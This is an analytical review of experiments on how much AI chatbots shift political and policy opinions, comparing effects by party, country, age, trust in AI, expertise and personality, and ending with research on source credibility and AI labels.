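The regression tables in the supplement show that the gap between the two chatbots' effects grew by 0.8 points for each standard deviation that people started closer to Trump. The predicted gap is 3.7 points for someone one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average and 2.1 points for someone equally far to the Harris side. Since supporters of a chatbot's candidate hardly moved, these gaps mostly reflect how far opponents moved. Trump supporters were therefore the ones who moved almost 4 points, and Science News reversed the two groups.

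Opponents had more room to move on the scale than supporters, which explains why they moved further. It does not so easily explain why Trump supporters moved further than Harris supporters, because both groups had most of the scale ahead of them when they heard the opposing case. The difference between the two groups is also small. Its 95 per cent interval runs from barely above zero (0.04) to 1.5 points per standard deviation, and the corresponding difference in stated vote choice was not significant.

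### Canada and Poland

In Canada the chatbots argued for the Liberal Mark Carney or the Conservative Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland for the liberal Rafał Trzaskowski or the conservative Karol Nawrocki. The effects were more than three times as large as in the United States. The table gives the gap between people whose chatbots argued for opposing candidates, first for the average participant and then for people who started one standard deviation to the left or right of the average. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard instructions.

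| Election | Participants | Average gap | Gap for people further left | Gap for people further right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 12.1 |

The gaps were larger among people on the right in all three elections, but only the American difference was statistically significant. The Polish difference also depended on the model. For each standard deviation towards Nawrocki, the gap grew by 6.2 points among people who talked with OpenAI's GPT but shrank by 1.3 points among those who talked with the Chinese model DeepSeek. If Polish conservatives were simply easier to persuade, the gap should have grown with both models.

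In the regression tables, the 10 points is the distance between two groups that moved in opposite directions, although news reports often describe it as the distance that opponents moved. The pro-Carney chatbot moved people 4.6 points towards Carney and the pro-Poilievre chatbot moved them 5.2 points towards Poilievre, while in Poland each chatbot moved people about 5.2 points. These averages include supporters, who had little room to move further, so opponents probably moved more than the average. On average, chatbots for the left and the right were about equally persuasive.

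Opinions of Harris and Trump may have been more settled. A model based mainly on people's starting preferences explains 94 per cent of the variation in their final preferences in the American data, compared with about 79 per cent in Canada and Poland. According to The Star, David Rand, one of the researchers, told AFP that roughly one in ten Canadian and Polish participants switched their vote.

Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. With these chatbots, the gap between the two sides fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski after talking with a pro-Nawrocki chatbot that used no facts. This looks like a backfire effect, but there was no neutral chat for comparison, so it could equally be regression to the mean.

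### Turnout and persistence

Supporters who already fully back a candidate can still become more likely to vote. In the United States, a chatbot that favored supporters' own candidate, compared with one that favored the opponent, raised stated likelihood of voting by 2.2 points among Trump supporters and 2.1 points among Harris supporters. The chatbots' attempts to discourage opponents from voting had no significant effect on either party's supporters.

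The other two elections gave less consistent results. In Canada, neither side's supporters became significantly more likely to vote overall. In Poland, the likelihood of voting rose by 4.4 points among Trzaskowski supporters under the standard instructions and fell by 2.0 points, which was not significant, among Nawrocki supporters. The pattern reversed under instructions the researchers call "non-specific", with a fall of about 1.6 points among Trzaskowski supporters and a rise of about 3.8 among Nawrocki supporters, so the results don't show a consistent party difference.

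Lin and colleagues questioned 84 per cent of the American participants again more than a month later. They compared each person's change since the start with their change right after the chat, and concluded that about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained. The figure would be a quarter if everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view.

This method can overstate persistence. If someone's opening answer was a mistake, both later answers would correct it, and the correction would look like lasting persuasion. Lin and colleagues checked the method with simulations, but these assume that people's first two answers contain no such errors. A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. In that comparison, 26 per cent of the original effect remained, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Neither approach shows a clear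 party difference. By the first method, 39 per cent of the effect on turnout remained among Harris supporters and 44 per cent among Trump supporters.

### Less accurate arguments for the right

The pro-Trump chatbot was rated less accurate than the pro-Harris chatbot. Lin and colleagues had an AI model from the company Perplexity check the chatbots' statements online and rate their accuracy from 0 to 100. Their analysis implies an average of about 88 for the pro-Harris chatbot's first message and 53 for the pro-Trump chatbot's. By the fourth message, the scores were about 92 and 83. When the researchers had 12 other models write opening messages for 400 of the participants, the pro-Trump messages were again less accurate. Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates were less accurate in the other countries too.

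The ratings are reasonably trustworthy. On a separate set of 207 news articles, Perplexity's scores correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, whose own ratings correlated with one another at only 0.62. A group of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, shown 80 of the chatbots' statements with Perplexity's verdicts, agreed on average with every verdict. But the scores measure one-sidedness as well as error. A passage praising Harris's transparency and another praising Trump's integrity both scored 0, partly because Perplexity rated them as heavily biased.

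Harris supporters may have moved less because they heard a weaker case with fewer sound facts, not because they were harder to persuade. The Canadian and Polish results count against this explanation, since the right-leaning chatbots there were also less accurate but moved people just as far. Inaccurate claims can persuade people who do not check them. American voters may have known more about Trump and noticed the errors, but the experiments did not test that.

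### The Massachusetts ballot measure

In 2024 Massachusetts voted on whether to legalise and regulate certain psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues grouped 501 participants by their support for the measure on a scale from 0 to 100. Strong opponents, who began below 20, talked with either a chatbot that argued for the measure or a neutral one. Strong supporters, who began above 80, talked with either a chatbot that argued against it or a neutral one. The persuasive chats moved opponents 14.8 points towards supporting the measure and supporters 5.6 points towards opposing it.

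Room to move can't account for most of that difference, because both groups started between 80 and 100 points from the end of the scale the chatbot argued for. Even if every opponent had started at 0 and every supporter at 80, closing the same share of the distance would have moved the opponents only 1.25 times as far as the supporters, but they moved 2.7 times as far.

The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, since it is 9.3 points with a standard error of 4.7, just short of significance at the 5 per cent level. The evidence for a difference is stronger on a second question, about legalising psychedelics in general, where opponents moved 17.2 points and supporters 5.1. Opponents may have moved more because the arguments for the measure were better than those against it, or because they had heard fewer of the other side's arguments. The researchers grouped people by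 their opinion of the measure and did not report the effects by party.

People in the middle of the scale, between 20 and 80, talked with a chatbot for one side or the other, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart. As in the two elections, this gap combines movements in opposite directions, so each chatbot moved people by about 11 points on average. As a share of the distance available, however, the middle group moved the most. Its combined movement was 23 per cent of the scale, while opponents closed between 15 and 19 per cent of their distance and supporters 6 or 7 per cent.

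### Larger effects towards the Democratic position

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found a larger difference between the parties' positions. In November 2025 they asked 6,157 Americans about one of two proposals: raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched an unrelated video. The rest talked with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 or Grok 4, which always argued against the view the person had just given.

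Claude raised the share of people who ended up on its side by 26.2 percentage points when it argued for a proposal (the Democratic position on both issues) and by 11.8 points when it argued against one. The other three models showed the same pattern, with effects of 17 to 21 points towards the Democratic position and 8 to 12 towards the Republican one.

But everyone who heard a party's case had started out opposed to it, so the Democratic and Republican cases were tested on different people. Chen and colleagues offer four possible explanations: the models argue better for Democratic positions, people who hold conservative positions are easier to persuade, the survey company's participants are unusual, or the result is peculiar to the two issues. Claude's results for each issue, in the paper's appendix, help to choose between these explanations.

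| Issue and measure | Arguing for the proposal | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition, change in the share on Claude's side | 31.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Tuition, movement on a five-point scale | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Minimum wage, change in the share on Claude's side | 20.1 points | 16.2 points |
| Minimum wage, movement on a five-point scale | 0.41 | 0.70 |

The choice of issues is the best supported of the four explanations. Almost all of the asymmetry comes from tuition. On the minimum wage, the difference in the share changing sides is small, and on the five-point scale it reverses for all four models, with people moving further towards the Republican position. The two measures can disagree because the share counts only people who change sides, while the scale also captures smaller shifts, such as from strong to mild support. Two issues are too few to show which is typical.

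The reversal also counts against the idea that people with conservative positions are easier to persuade in general. Many of the people Claude persuaded on the tuition proposal may have been Democrats who disagreed with their party. Participants liked Harris better than Trump on average, but their average support for the proposal was below the midpoint of the scale.

An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, in August 2025, is relevant to whether the models argue better for Democratic positions. A chatbot arguing for the tuition proposal had an effect of 20.3 percentage points, and one arguing against the minimum wage increase had an effect of 13.6. A human campaign video for the tuition proposal had an effect of 13.5 points, while an advertisement against the wage increase, which the researchers had tested in a previous study, had an estimated effect of 5.9. The gap between the human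 messages was at least as large as the gap between the chatbots, which suggests that the chatbots' gap did not come from the models. This evidence is weak, because one of the two advertisements may have been better made.

All the participants came from Prolific. Before the chat, they rated the minimum wage increase about 4.1 out of 5 on average, so its opponents were a small minority. Conservatives who join a mostly liberal panel may be more open to liberal arguments than conservatives elsewhere, but the experiment has no sample from outside Prolific for comparison.

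### When the model argues against a person's party

The August 2026 version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that assigned the direction of arguments at random. Researchers need random assignment to separate the effect of an argument's direction from the effect of who hears it. The participants were 1,523 Americans recruited through Prolific (610 Democrats, 550 Republicans and 363 independents). Each person considered one proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, police and taxes.

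For each topic, software randomly assigned participants to either no chat or a three-minute chat with one kind of model. Some models had instructions to argue the liberal or conservative side. Others had no such instructions, but the researchers had chosen them because their answers to survey questions on that topic leaned strongly to one side. There was also a balanced chatbot. Participants then said only whether they supported or opposed the proposal, and the researchers had not asked for their opinion beforehand.

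Only the steered models were persuasive. Unsteered conversations had an estimated effect of −0.2 percentage points, and steering increased the effect by 10.6 points. The uncertainty range around the unsteered estimate excludes the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. They stopped recruiting early because more participants were very unlikely to change the result. When the models answered survey questions as if they were voters, every model's answers favored the Democratic side. A model can thus give left-leaning answers without detectably changing the views of people who talk to it for a few minutes.

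Both kinds of steering worked, but conservative steering seems to have worked better. It multiplied the odds of a conservative answer by 2.16, while liberal steering multiplied the odds of a liberal answer by about 1.54. This is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. But different models were used for each side, and the proposals also differed, so the result does not show that conservative arguments are generally more persuasive, though it does make a general advantage for Democratic positions less likely.

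Aldahoul and colleagues found that messages from a model moved people less when they argued for the opposing party's side than when they argued for their own party's side. The difference was about 6 percentage points (odds ratio 0.51, 95 per cent interval 0.31 to 0.83). The researchers had predicted that the two kinds of message would have about the same effect.

Aldahoul and colleagues describe this as a reversal that needs replication, for good reason. It contradicts both their pilot study and their prediction. It remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests only when they combined steered and unsteered conversations, and much of that combined data comes from models that had no persuasive effect on average. In the steered conversations alone, the estimate was similar but not significant after correction.

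### Why opponents moved more in one study and less in another

The result appears to conflict with the American election experiment, in which voters moved further when the chatbot argued against their candidate. This is partly because the two experiments measured different things. Suppose a Trump supporter moves from 90 to 86 on a scale of support for him after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot. Lin and colleagues would record a change of 4 points, but a question with only two answers would show no change. Now suppose a Democrat who is slightly against a gun control proposal moves from 45 to 51 on a scale of support after hearing the Democratic case. The move is only 6 points, but the two-answer question would show that this person changed sides.

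Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote. The pro-Harris chatbot gained her about as many votes among people who already leaned towards her as among people who leaned towards Trump, and the pro-Trump chatbot's gains were also similar in the two groups. On the 100-point scale, by contrast, the chatbots had moved opponents more than supporters. Some of the votes gained among supporters probably came from people who preferred the candidate but had not planned to vote.

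People hearing their own party's case also had more room to move in the policy experiment than in the election experiment. Supporters in the election had little room to move further towards their candidate, but parties are less united on particular proposals about policing or taxes. If 30 per cent of Democrats disagree with the liberal side of a proposal, a liberal chatbot could still win them over.

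Another difference is that the chatbots in the election experiment were given each voter's starting preference and reasons beforehand, and could answer an opponent's objections directly. Aldahoul and colleagues' models had only three minutes and were not told the person's position, which may have made opponents harder to persuade.

These differences can explain why opponents' larger movement would shrink or disappear, but not why it would reverse. If everyone moves by the same small amount on a question with two answers, more people will switch answers in whichever group has more people close to the dividing line, which could be either group. Aldahoul and colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand, so their data can't show how many people in each party were close to that line. The reversal may be real, or it may be a false positive from testing several moderators.

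### Whether party itself makes a difference

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had Americans debate either a person or an AI. They also found that Republicans yielded more, and this was true with both kinds of opponent, which suggests that the difference is not specific to AI. Republicans may be easier to persuade in general, but the choice of debate topics or the kind of Republican who takes part in online studies could also explain the result, as with the results of Chen and colleagues.

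In Walter's depolarisation trials, chats with AI instead moved people towards the midpoint of the scale. Democrats and Republicans who start on opposite sides then move in opposite directions, and the party that starts further from the midpoint could move more even if both were equally susceptible. Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern, so only movement beyond that of a control group counts as persuasion.

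The evidence does not establish a stable party difference. Trump supporters moved about 1.5 points further than Harris supporters, but similar differences in Canada and Poland were not significant, and the Polish one appeared with only one of the two models. The much larger difference that Chen and colleagues found comes mainly from a single issue. If conservatives were generally easier to persuade, they should also have moved further on the minimum wage, but on the five-point scale they moved less. People on the right may still have a small tendency to move further, since the differences in all the election experiments and in the debates between Americans are in that direction.

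None of these designs could isolate such a tendency. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned the direction of the argument and measured opinions before and after, but their election experiments had no neutral chat, and each covered only one pair of candidates. Chen and colleagues had a control group and measured opinions beforehand, but did not randomly assign the direction. Aldahoul and colleagues randomly assigned the direction across four topics and had a control group, but did not measure opinions beforehand. An experiment that combined these features, with many issues and equally good arguments on both sides, could separate differences between the parties' voters from differences in the arguments they heard.

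## Chatbot experiments compared by age, education, trust and personality

Chatbots could also be less persuasive to older people than to younger people, or more persuasive to people who trust AI than to people who don't. The evidence on these differences is weaker than the evidence on party differences. Most of it comes from exploratory analyses, and the largest set of experiments mainly tested how far AI outperforms human persuaders in each group rather than how much AI persuades each group.

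### AI's lead over human persuaders

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The experiments tested AI against 132 ordinary people recruited online, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Compared with a neutral chat, AI moved opinions by 13.9 points and the ordinary people moved them by 4.7. The most persuasive humans, debaters who had studied how the AI beat them, moved opinions by 9.7 points.

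The researchers divided participants in 14 ways, using demographic, political and psychological characteristics chosen in advance. This produced 49 groups, and AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them, by 3.3 to 9.0 points. The 45 results are not independent, because the same people appear in all 14 divisions. The other four groups may have been too small to show a lead.

AI's lead varied significantly only with people's initial attitude and knowledge of the issue, not with any demographic characteristic. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

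AI's lead over human persuaders can be the same among young and old people even if AI doesn't persuade both groups equally well. Suppose that humans move older people by 3 points and AI moves them by 9, while humans move younger people by 9 points and AI moves them by 15. AI's lead is 6 points in both groups, but it moves the younger people much further. A difference in the lead is also ambiguous. If the lead is smaller among people who know an issue well, they may be harder for AI to move or easier for humans to move.

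AI's lead may vary so little because it seems to come from the amount of information the AI gives. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Everyone who talked with the unrestricted AI received a large amount of information, whatever their age or income. People who already knew the issue would have found less of it new, which fits the AI's smaller lead among them.

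Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with different kinds of human persuader. Some of the 48 per cent would have switched even after a neutral chat, so AI did not cause all of these changes.

When 2,782 participants rated the same positions again months later, the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the effect of AI had fallen to 1.9 points (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). Lasting differences between groups are almost impossible to detect when the average effect is this small. If the sample were split into two equal groups, their effects would have to differ by about 3 points, more than the average effect itself, for the difference to be statistically significant.

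### Age and other demographic characteristics

The clearest sign that age matters comes from the Polish election experiment, in which older participants changed their opinions less. Lin and colleagues used a causal forest to compare 18 characteristics, including age, income, education, gender and trust in AI. Age ranked first, based on how often the trees in the forest split participants on each characteristic. The researchers then estimated the effect at different ages while holding the other characteristics at their medians. These included trust in AI, everyday use of AI and political interest, so those characteristics probably don't explain the age difference. Older voters may have had more time to settle their opinions, but the experiment did not test this.

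The ranking is weak evidence because some characteristic has to come first, even if none of them matters. A ranking based on splits also favours age over gender, because a tree can split people by age in dozens of places but by gender in only one. In a similar analysis of the Canadian experiment, with ethnicity as a nineteenth characteristic, trust in AI ranked first instead of age.

In an Italian project called Talk2AI, age was not an important predictor of how much people said AI chats had changed their opinions. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on 770 adults who each had four weekly chats with one of four AI models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each chat, participants said how much it had changed their views. Age did help to predict how firmly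 people held their original position and how human the chatbot seemed to them, with older people giving higher ratings on both.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) found that older and more educated people were more resistant to misleading AI explanations, while people who already trusted AI were less resistant. However, the study was about decisions made with AI assistance, not political opinions.

The political experiments provide very little evidence on whether persuasion varies by education, gender, income or ethnicity. The forests in Poland and Canada included the first three, and only the Canadian forest included ethnicity. None of the four ranked first in either country. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded age, gender, education and income in their American experiment, but used them only to adjust their estimates. Adjusting for education accounts for any difference in opinion between graduates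 and other people, but it does not show whether a chat changes graduates' opinions by a different amount, which would require a separate test.

The main experiments also leave out much of the world's population. They concerned politics or public issues in the United States, Canada, Britain, Poland and Italy. Hackenburg and colleagues accepted only participants aged 18 or over, and Talk2AI recruited people between 18 and 69. Applying the results to teenagers, people in their eighties or voters in India or Nigeria would be guesswork. Even the direction of a difference between groups could change, because a group's average trust in AI, experience with it and prior knowledge of the issue vary by country.

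### Trust in AI

Canadians who generally trusted AI moved further than those who did not, and no other characteristic ranked higher in the Canadian forest analysis. Aldahoul and colleagues tested the same idea more strictly, preregistering their hypothesis and measuring people's trust in language models before the chats. They found no significant difference by trust in steered chats, unsteered chats or both combined.

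These results are easier to reconcile than they appear, because a high rank in the Canadian study could be partly luck. The ranking comes from an exploratory search through 19 characteristics, using only the 766 people whose chatbots had the standard instructions. The researchers also set some of those people aside to estimate the effects.

The American test makes a large influence of trust unlikely, but it could have missed a modest one. Many of its chats were unsteered, and those had no detectable effect on average. A rough calculation from the published estimates for other characteristics suggests that trust would have had to change the effect of the steered chats by more than a fifth per standard deviation to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests.

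Trust was also the strongest predictor of changes of opinion in Talk2AI. Carrillo and colleagues measured it with eight questions about attitudes towards AI assistants. However, participants estimated their own change of opinion, and such estimates can be badly wrong, as the death penalty experiments showed. People who trust AI may also be more willing to credit it with changing their minds. And people who choose high numbers on questionnaires will tend to report both more trust and more change, even if the two are unrelated.

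*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that trust drives persuasion. People who knew more about AI trusted its competence less, but they were not significantly harder to persuade. The study also varied how warm the chatbot was and how closely it tailored its replies to the person's situation. Both affected persuasion, but there was no evidence that they did so by changing trust.

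To test whether trust itself makes a difference, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) changed it by giving AI assistants different track records in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first experiment, 123 American undergraduates answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an assistant. Depending on the student's group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student.

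In that last conversation, students adopted the assistant's answer 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right before, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. Students followed even the always-wrong assistant more than the roughly 40 per cent of the time that the researchers expected by chance, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. People can evidently say they distrust an assistant and still follow its advice, which is a problem for any study that uses stated trust to predict persuasion.

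Most of this learning depended on being told the correct answers. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues chose a final question that each student had answered correctly and confidently, and had the assistant argue for the wrong answer. With feedback, the assistant that had always been right succeeded 67 per cent of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Voters rarely get such feedback on political arguments, so they may have few chances to learn which chatbots deserve their trust.

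The experiments show that a poor track record can make an AI less persuasive on factual questions. This makes the Canadian result more plausible, but it does not establish that people who start out with more trust change their views more on political questions.

### Knowledge and expertise

Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether political interest, the variety of news that people followed and familiarity with language models changed how much a chatbot persuaded them. None made a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, although informed people might be expected to resist more because they can spot errors and have heard many of the arguments before. Political interest appeared to strengthen the effect of unsteered chats and weaken that of steered ones, while the belief that AI is neutral appeared to do the reverse. The researchers regard both patterns as noise, which seems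 right because neither characteristic had a consistent effect across the two kinds of chat.

Expertise did not protect the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues either. Those who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were more confident and gave more accurate answers to begin with, but the assistants persuaded them just as often. In probability, the more expert students were if anything slightly easier to persuade. Only 3 per cent of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the result applies to students who had taken a few more courses than their classmates rather than to experts such as physicists.

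Knowing the answer to the particular question did help, provided that the person was also sure of it. Jones and colleagues estimated how often the AI would succeed at different levels of confidence:

| Student's first answer | AI's success when the student was 50% confident | AI's success when the student was 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82% | 60% |
| Incorrect | 83% | 77% |

Confidence made students with correct answers considerably harder to persuade, but its effect on those with incorrect answers was small and not statistically significant. Students who were both confident and correct resisted best, perhaps because they could explain why the assistant was wrong.

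This may also explain why AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew the issue. That measure covered knowledge of the topic being discussed, whereas an interest in politics or a physics course may not help with a particular argument. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

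### Need for cognition

The most direct conflict in this research concerns need for cognition, psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. In Talk2AI, people with a greater need for cognition reported that the chats changed their opinions more. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, they were harder to persuade. Each additional standard deviation in need for cognition lowered the AI's success rate by 3.9 percentage points and the shift in confidence towards its answer by 3.6 points. After correction for multiple tests, the result for confidence remained significant, but the result for success narrowly missed significance.

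Differences between the tasks could explain the conflict. According to the elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory of persuasion, people who think hard about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while others rely more on cues such as fluent language or a confident tone. Thinking hard should therefore make people easier to persuade when the arguments are good and harder to persuade when they are bad. Jones and colleagues' assistants often defended a wrong answer. One such answer was that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its tenth-day size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine. A student who works through the problem will find the mistake. In Talk2AI, the chatbots discussed open questions at length, and a participant who thought carefully could find something worth accepting.

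If this explanation is correct, need for cognition should protect people from false claims but not from true ones. Researchers could test this by comparing its effect for both kinds of claim in one experiment. The explanation also implies that neither result generalizes well to politics as a whole, because the quality of a chatbot's political arguments varies with the issue, the side and the model.

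Differences in the studies' methods and samples may also explain the results. Jones and colleagues recorded whether people switched answers, while Carrillo and colleagues asked people to judge their own change of opinion. People who enjoy thinking may be more willing to say that a discussion influenced them. The Italian participants also had ten exchanges in each of four chats, and the website prompted them to challenge the chatbot's statements, whereas conversations in the first American experiment averaged little more than a minute. Talk2AI invited 2,545 people, and only 814 completed all four chats. Those who did must have had some patience with long conversations about climate change or mathematics, so those low in need for cognition may not be typical of people with that trait.

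### Personality and general susceptibility

Agreeable and extraverted people also reported larger changes of opinion in Talk2AI. Agreeable people may be more open to argument, or they may be more polite when answering questions about whether the conversation influenced them. In *Personalized to Persuade*, agreeable and conscientious people trusted the chatbot more, but trust did not explain persuasion in that study, so their higher trust doesn't show that they were easier to persuade.

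The Talk2AI paper's title overstates its evidence by claiming that AI can persuade "only" psychologically susceptible people. The paper's models predict that people with certain traits will report more change, but they do not predict that everyone else will report none. The paper also describes no control group.

The same data suggest that the traits researchers usually measure miss most of the differences between people in how much change they report. In one statistical model, the measured characteristics of participants and their conversations explained 17 per cent of the variation in reported change. Adding a separate baseline for each participant raised this to 55 per cent. Some people consistently reported more change than others from week to week, and their age, education, trust and personality scores did not explain why. Part of this may be a stable habit of giving high or low ratings,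 but some of it could be real differences in susceptibility that no existing questionnaire measures.

Jones and colleagues used the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a questionnaire whose ten parts cover traits linked to persuadability in other settings. Within individual experiments, it predicted persuasion weakly and inconsistently. When the researchers combined three experiments, the AI's success rate rose by 3.9 percentage points with each standard deviation on the scale. Someone one standard deviation above average would thus be persuaded about 8 percentage points more often than someone one standard deviation below. That difference is much smaller than the 34-point difference in the first experiment between the assistant that had always been right and the one that had always been wrong.

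Students also filled in the questionnaire after the conversations. Some had just learned that they had repeatedly believed false claims, and this may have led them to describe themselves as more gullible. If so, the scale partly measured the effect of the experiment. A person's susceptibility is also not necessarily fixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found that a general warning before the chat can reduce it.

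The table lists the evidence for each characteristic. "Strength" means how strong the evidence is that the characteristic affects how much AI changes people's opinions on political or social issues, so a solid result from a different task still counts as weak.

| Characteristic | Studies | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older age | Lin and colleagues; Carrillo and colleagues; *When AI Persuades* | Less movement in Poland; little relation to reported change in Italy; more resistance to misleading explanations | Weak: the political result is exploratory |
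| More education | *When AI Persuades* | More resistance to misleading explanations | Very weak: different task |
| Gender, income, ethnicity | Lin and colleagues | No clear direction | Very weak: none ranked first, and ethnicity appears only in Canada |
| Trust in AI | Lin and colleagues; Aldahoul and colleagues; Carrillo and colleagues; Jones and colleagues | More movement in Canada and Italy; no difference in the preregistered American test; a bad track record reduces persuasion if people get feedback | Mixed: a small influence is plausible, a large one unlikely |
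| Familiarity with AI or knowledge of it | Aldahoul and colleagues; *Personalized to Persuade* | No significant difference | Moderate evidence against a large influence |
| Political interest and variety of news | Aldahoul and colleagues | No significant difference | Moderate evidence against a large influence, from one experiment |
| Initial disagreement | Hackenburg and colleagues | Larger lead for AI over humans | Strong for the lead, which partly reflects room to move |
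| Knowledge of the issue | Hackenburg and colleagues | Smaller lead for AI over humans | Strong for the lead, weak for AI's own effect |
| Self-rated expertise | Jones and colleagues | No protection | Weak: factual questions, students, few experts |
| Need for cognition | Carrillo and colleagues; Jones and colleagues | More reported change in one, less persuasion in the other | Conflicting: the tasks and measures differ |
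| Agreeableness and extraversion | Carrillo and colleagues | More reported change | Weak: self-reports without a control group |
| General susceptibility score | Jones and colleagues | More persuasion | Weak: small effect on factual questions, measured after the chats |

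## Experiments that change who the speaker seems to be

A message can persuade one group more than another because that group trusts the speaker more. Comparing people who do and don't trust AI can't isolate the effect of trust, since the two groups also differ in other ways. A cleaner method is to keep the message fixed and randomly vary what people believe about its author. An "AI" label barely affects how much people change their views in most of these experiments, but a warning that the AI is biased against their party affects it considerably.

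### Source credibility before chatbots

In 1951, the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles under the names of different sources. Some students thought an article about atomic submarines came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. On balance, the articles changed opinions in the intended direction 23 per cent of the time when the source was trusted and 7 per cent when it was not. Both groups remembered the facts equally well, so the students who resisted had not simply paid less attention.

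Psychologists call this quality source credibility. They usually divide it into expertise (whether the speaker knows the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker would tell it).

Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared. Students who had read the trusted source had moved back towards their old views, while those who had read the distrusted source had moved closer to its position. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people stop connecting an argument with its source before they forget the argument itself. The delayed rise in persuasion became known as the sleeper effect. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald failed to find it in seven experiments in 1974. In 1988, Greenwald, Anthony Pratkanis and their colleagues produced it reliably, but only when people read the message before learning of a reason to distrust its source. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín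 also found that this order matters.

In 2004, Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of research on credibility. Credible sources usually persuaded more, but their advantage shrank when people learned who the speaker was only after the message. A less credible source sometimes did better with people who already agreed with the message.

According to the elaboration likelihood model, credibility should also matter most when people don't weigh the argument. In a 1981 experiment by Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman, students heard a proposal for compulsory final exams. Those who expected to take the exams responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while those who expected to leave before the exams began responded mainly to the expertise of the source. People have to pay attention to a chatbot that answers their own objections, so the theory predicts that its label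 will make little difference.

### Endorsements by party leaders

In politics, the most familiar clue about a message is which party's leaders agree with it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether such clues stop people from listening to arguments. The researchers showed Americans 48 messages with arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position.

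According to a press release from MIT Sloan (2023), the leader's position influenced people but did not make them ignore or discount the arguments against it. Rand writes in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that partisans treated the leader's view and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence, and that this held across issues and demographic groups. Suppose an argument alone moves Republicans 5 points towards a policy, and learning that Trump opposes it moves them 4 points away. Together, the two would move them about 1 point towards the policy. Anyone who saw only this 1-point shift might wrongly conclude that Republicans had ignored the argument.

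Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results and found them robust to additional checks. But the original experiment presented the leaders' positions without the talking points that partisan media usually supply, so it may understate how much leaders can weaken an argument's effect.

Endorsements can still widen differences between groups. *Endorsements vs. information* describes experiments run with health authorities during the COVID-19 pandemic. Partisan endorsers often lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated, and an endorsement by Trump polarised those intentions. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often raised intentions and rarely polarised them. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear information about a policy also made people rely less on their party's position, whereas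 encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect.

### Messages with and without an AI label

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested AI labels on short written arguments. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message of about 100 words on one of four policies: geoengineering, importing drugs, salaries for college athletes, or social media platforms' liability for harmful posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all the messages, and the researchers had corrected its factual errors. The researchers told some participants that the author was an "expert AI model", told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

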